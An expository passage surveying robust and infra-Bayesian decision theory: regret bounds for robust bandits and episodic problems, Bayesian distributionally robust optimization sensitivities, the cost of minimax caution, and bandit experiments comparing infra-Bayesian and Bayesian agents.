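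Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let the environment pick a new distribution from the true set in every round, in response to everything the agent has done. They chose this standard because the usual comparison, with the best action in hindsight, can make regret grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They give bounds for two kinds of problem, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

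- In robust linear bandits, where linear equations restrict the outcomes each arm can have, regret grows at most as √T.
- In T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, regret is at most of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

If the regret bound grows as √T, quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret. If several hypotheses are true at once, the agent does about as well as the most favorable of them guarantees.

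Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not practical to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a polynomial-time algorithm that still has regret of order √T for linear problems where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. No algorithm can improve on that rate, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they probably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

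Their simpler warm-up algorithm shows how a worst-case agent can still explore. The agent keeps a set of average outcomes that its experience suggests are possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case in that set. The set starts small, so the worst cases look too good and the agent tries arms it knows little about. It plays each chosen arm for a block of n rounds and enlarges the set if the average outcome falls outside it. The number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of n, and each adds at most about one block's worth of regret. Noise in the averages adds about 1/√n of regret per round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) when n is T^(2/3).

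Both papers study problems in which the agent can recover from mistakes, because every arm remains available in the next round and every episode starts from the same state. Their bounds therefore don't cover a single irreversible press of the button. In Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, each action has a worst-case value of 0 if the set contains both worlds. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of ½ per step, but the agent still has an even chance of ending up in hell forever.

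### What learning removes

If the data settle which hypothesis is true, one might expect the set to stop mattering. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that this is only half right. They consider a single decision by an agent that has already updated its beliefs about an unknown quantity θ. The agent allows for an error of size ε in its posterior over θ and an error of size δ in its likelihoods. For small errors and a smooth measure of their size, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

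expected cost + k√ε × (standard deviation, over θ, of the expected cost given θ) + k√δ × (average, over θ, of the standard deviation of the cost given θ)

where k depends on the measure. Gotoh and colleagues call the factor that multiplies √ε posterior sensitivity and the factor that multiplies √δ likelihood sensitivity.

For example, a ticket might pay 1 if a coin lands heads, which happens 60% of the time. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the coin's bias is about 0.05, and after 10,000 it is about 0.005. Posterior sensitivity shrinks with it. But the payout on one toss has a standard deviation of 0.49 even if the agent knows the bias exactly, so likelihood sensitivity remains. In Gotoh and colleagues' own example, a seller sets a price when demand is noisy. At the best price, likelihood sensitivity is about 21 whether or not the seller knows the demand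 curve, while posterior sensitivity drops to zero once the seller knows it. Acemoglu and colleagues' agents, who disagreed about what their signals meant, had a related problem that more data did not remove.

Gotoh and colleagues place the set around the posterior, so their result is less reassuring about small changes to the prior. A small set around the prior can become a large one around the posterior after improbable data. Posterior sensitivity is also zero for an agent that is certain of something false, because their smooth measures only allow reweighting hypotheses that still have positive posterior probability.

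### The price of caution

Abraham Wald's older minimax rule uses no prior and judges each action by the worst hypothesis. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* objects that the rule treats every situation with extreme pessimism. A contamination set gives the worst payoff a weight of only ε, but even that can be too much. If we add a hypothesis under which pressing the button has a payoff of minus a million, an ε of one in a million is enough to stop the agent from ever pressing it.

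The caution can also disappear. If the set includes a world in which the agent loses 99 whatever it does, the ε term is the same for both actions, and the threshold for pressing returns to exactly 1%. The same would happen to AIXI. Some computable environment gives a reward of 0 forever whatever the agent does, so every policy has a worst payoff of 0. Contaminating AIXI's prior with arbitrary environments therefore leaves its ranking of policies unchanged and doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior.

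An agent gives up less by being cautious when it can test easily. With the 500 free tests from the earlier example, A's plan to press after 500 clean results has a worst-case value of 0.982 when ε = 0.002, slightly below its ordinary value of 0.985. The worst-case agent therefore tests and then presses, as the ordinary one does.

An agent that has no way to learn can stay cautious forever. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, possibly to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, and it would continue even if the first arm kept giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice as correct because past rewards don't help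 predict the next one in this experiment. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would make the same choice.

Another of their experiments measures the loss directly. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the first arm sometimes loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected value.

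| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Using the set of hypotheses protects the agent from a disastrous prior when most worlds are risky, but when most are safe, its regret is about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian. The good and bad priors in the risky case are 0.98 apart in total variation, so the experiment tests whether the set protects against a large error in the prior, not a small one.
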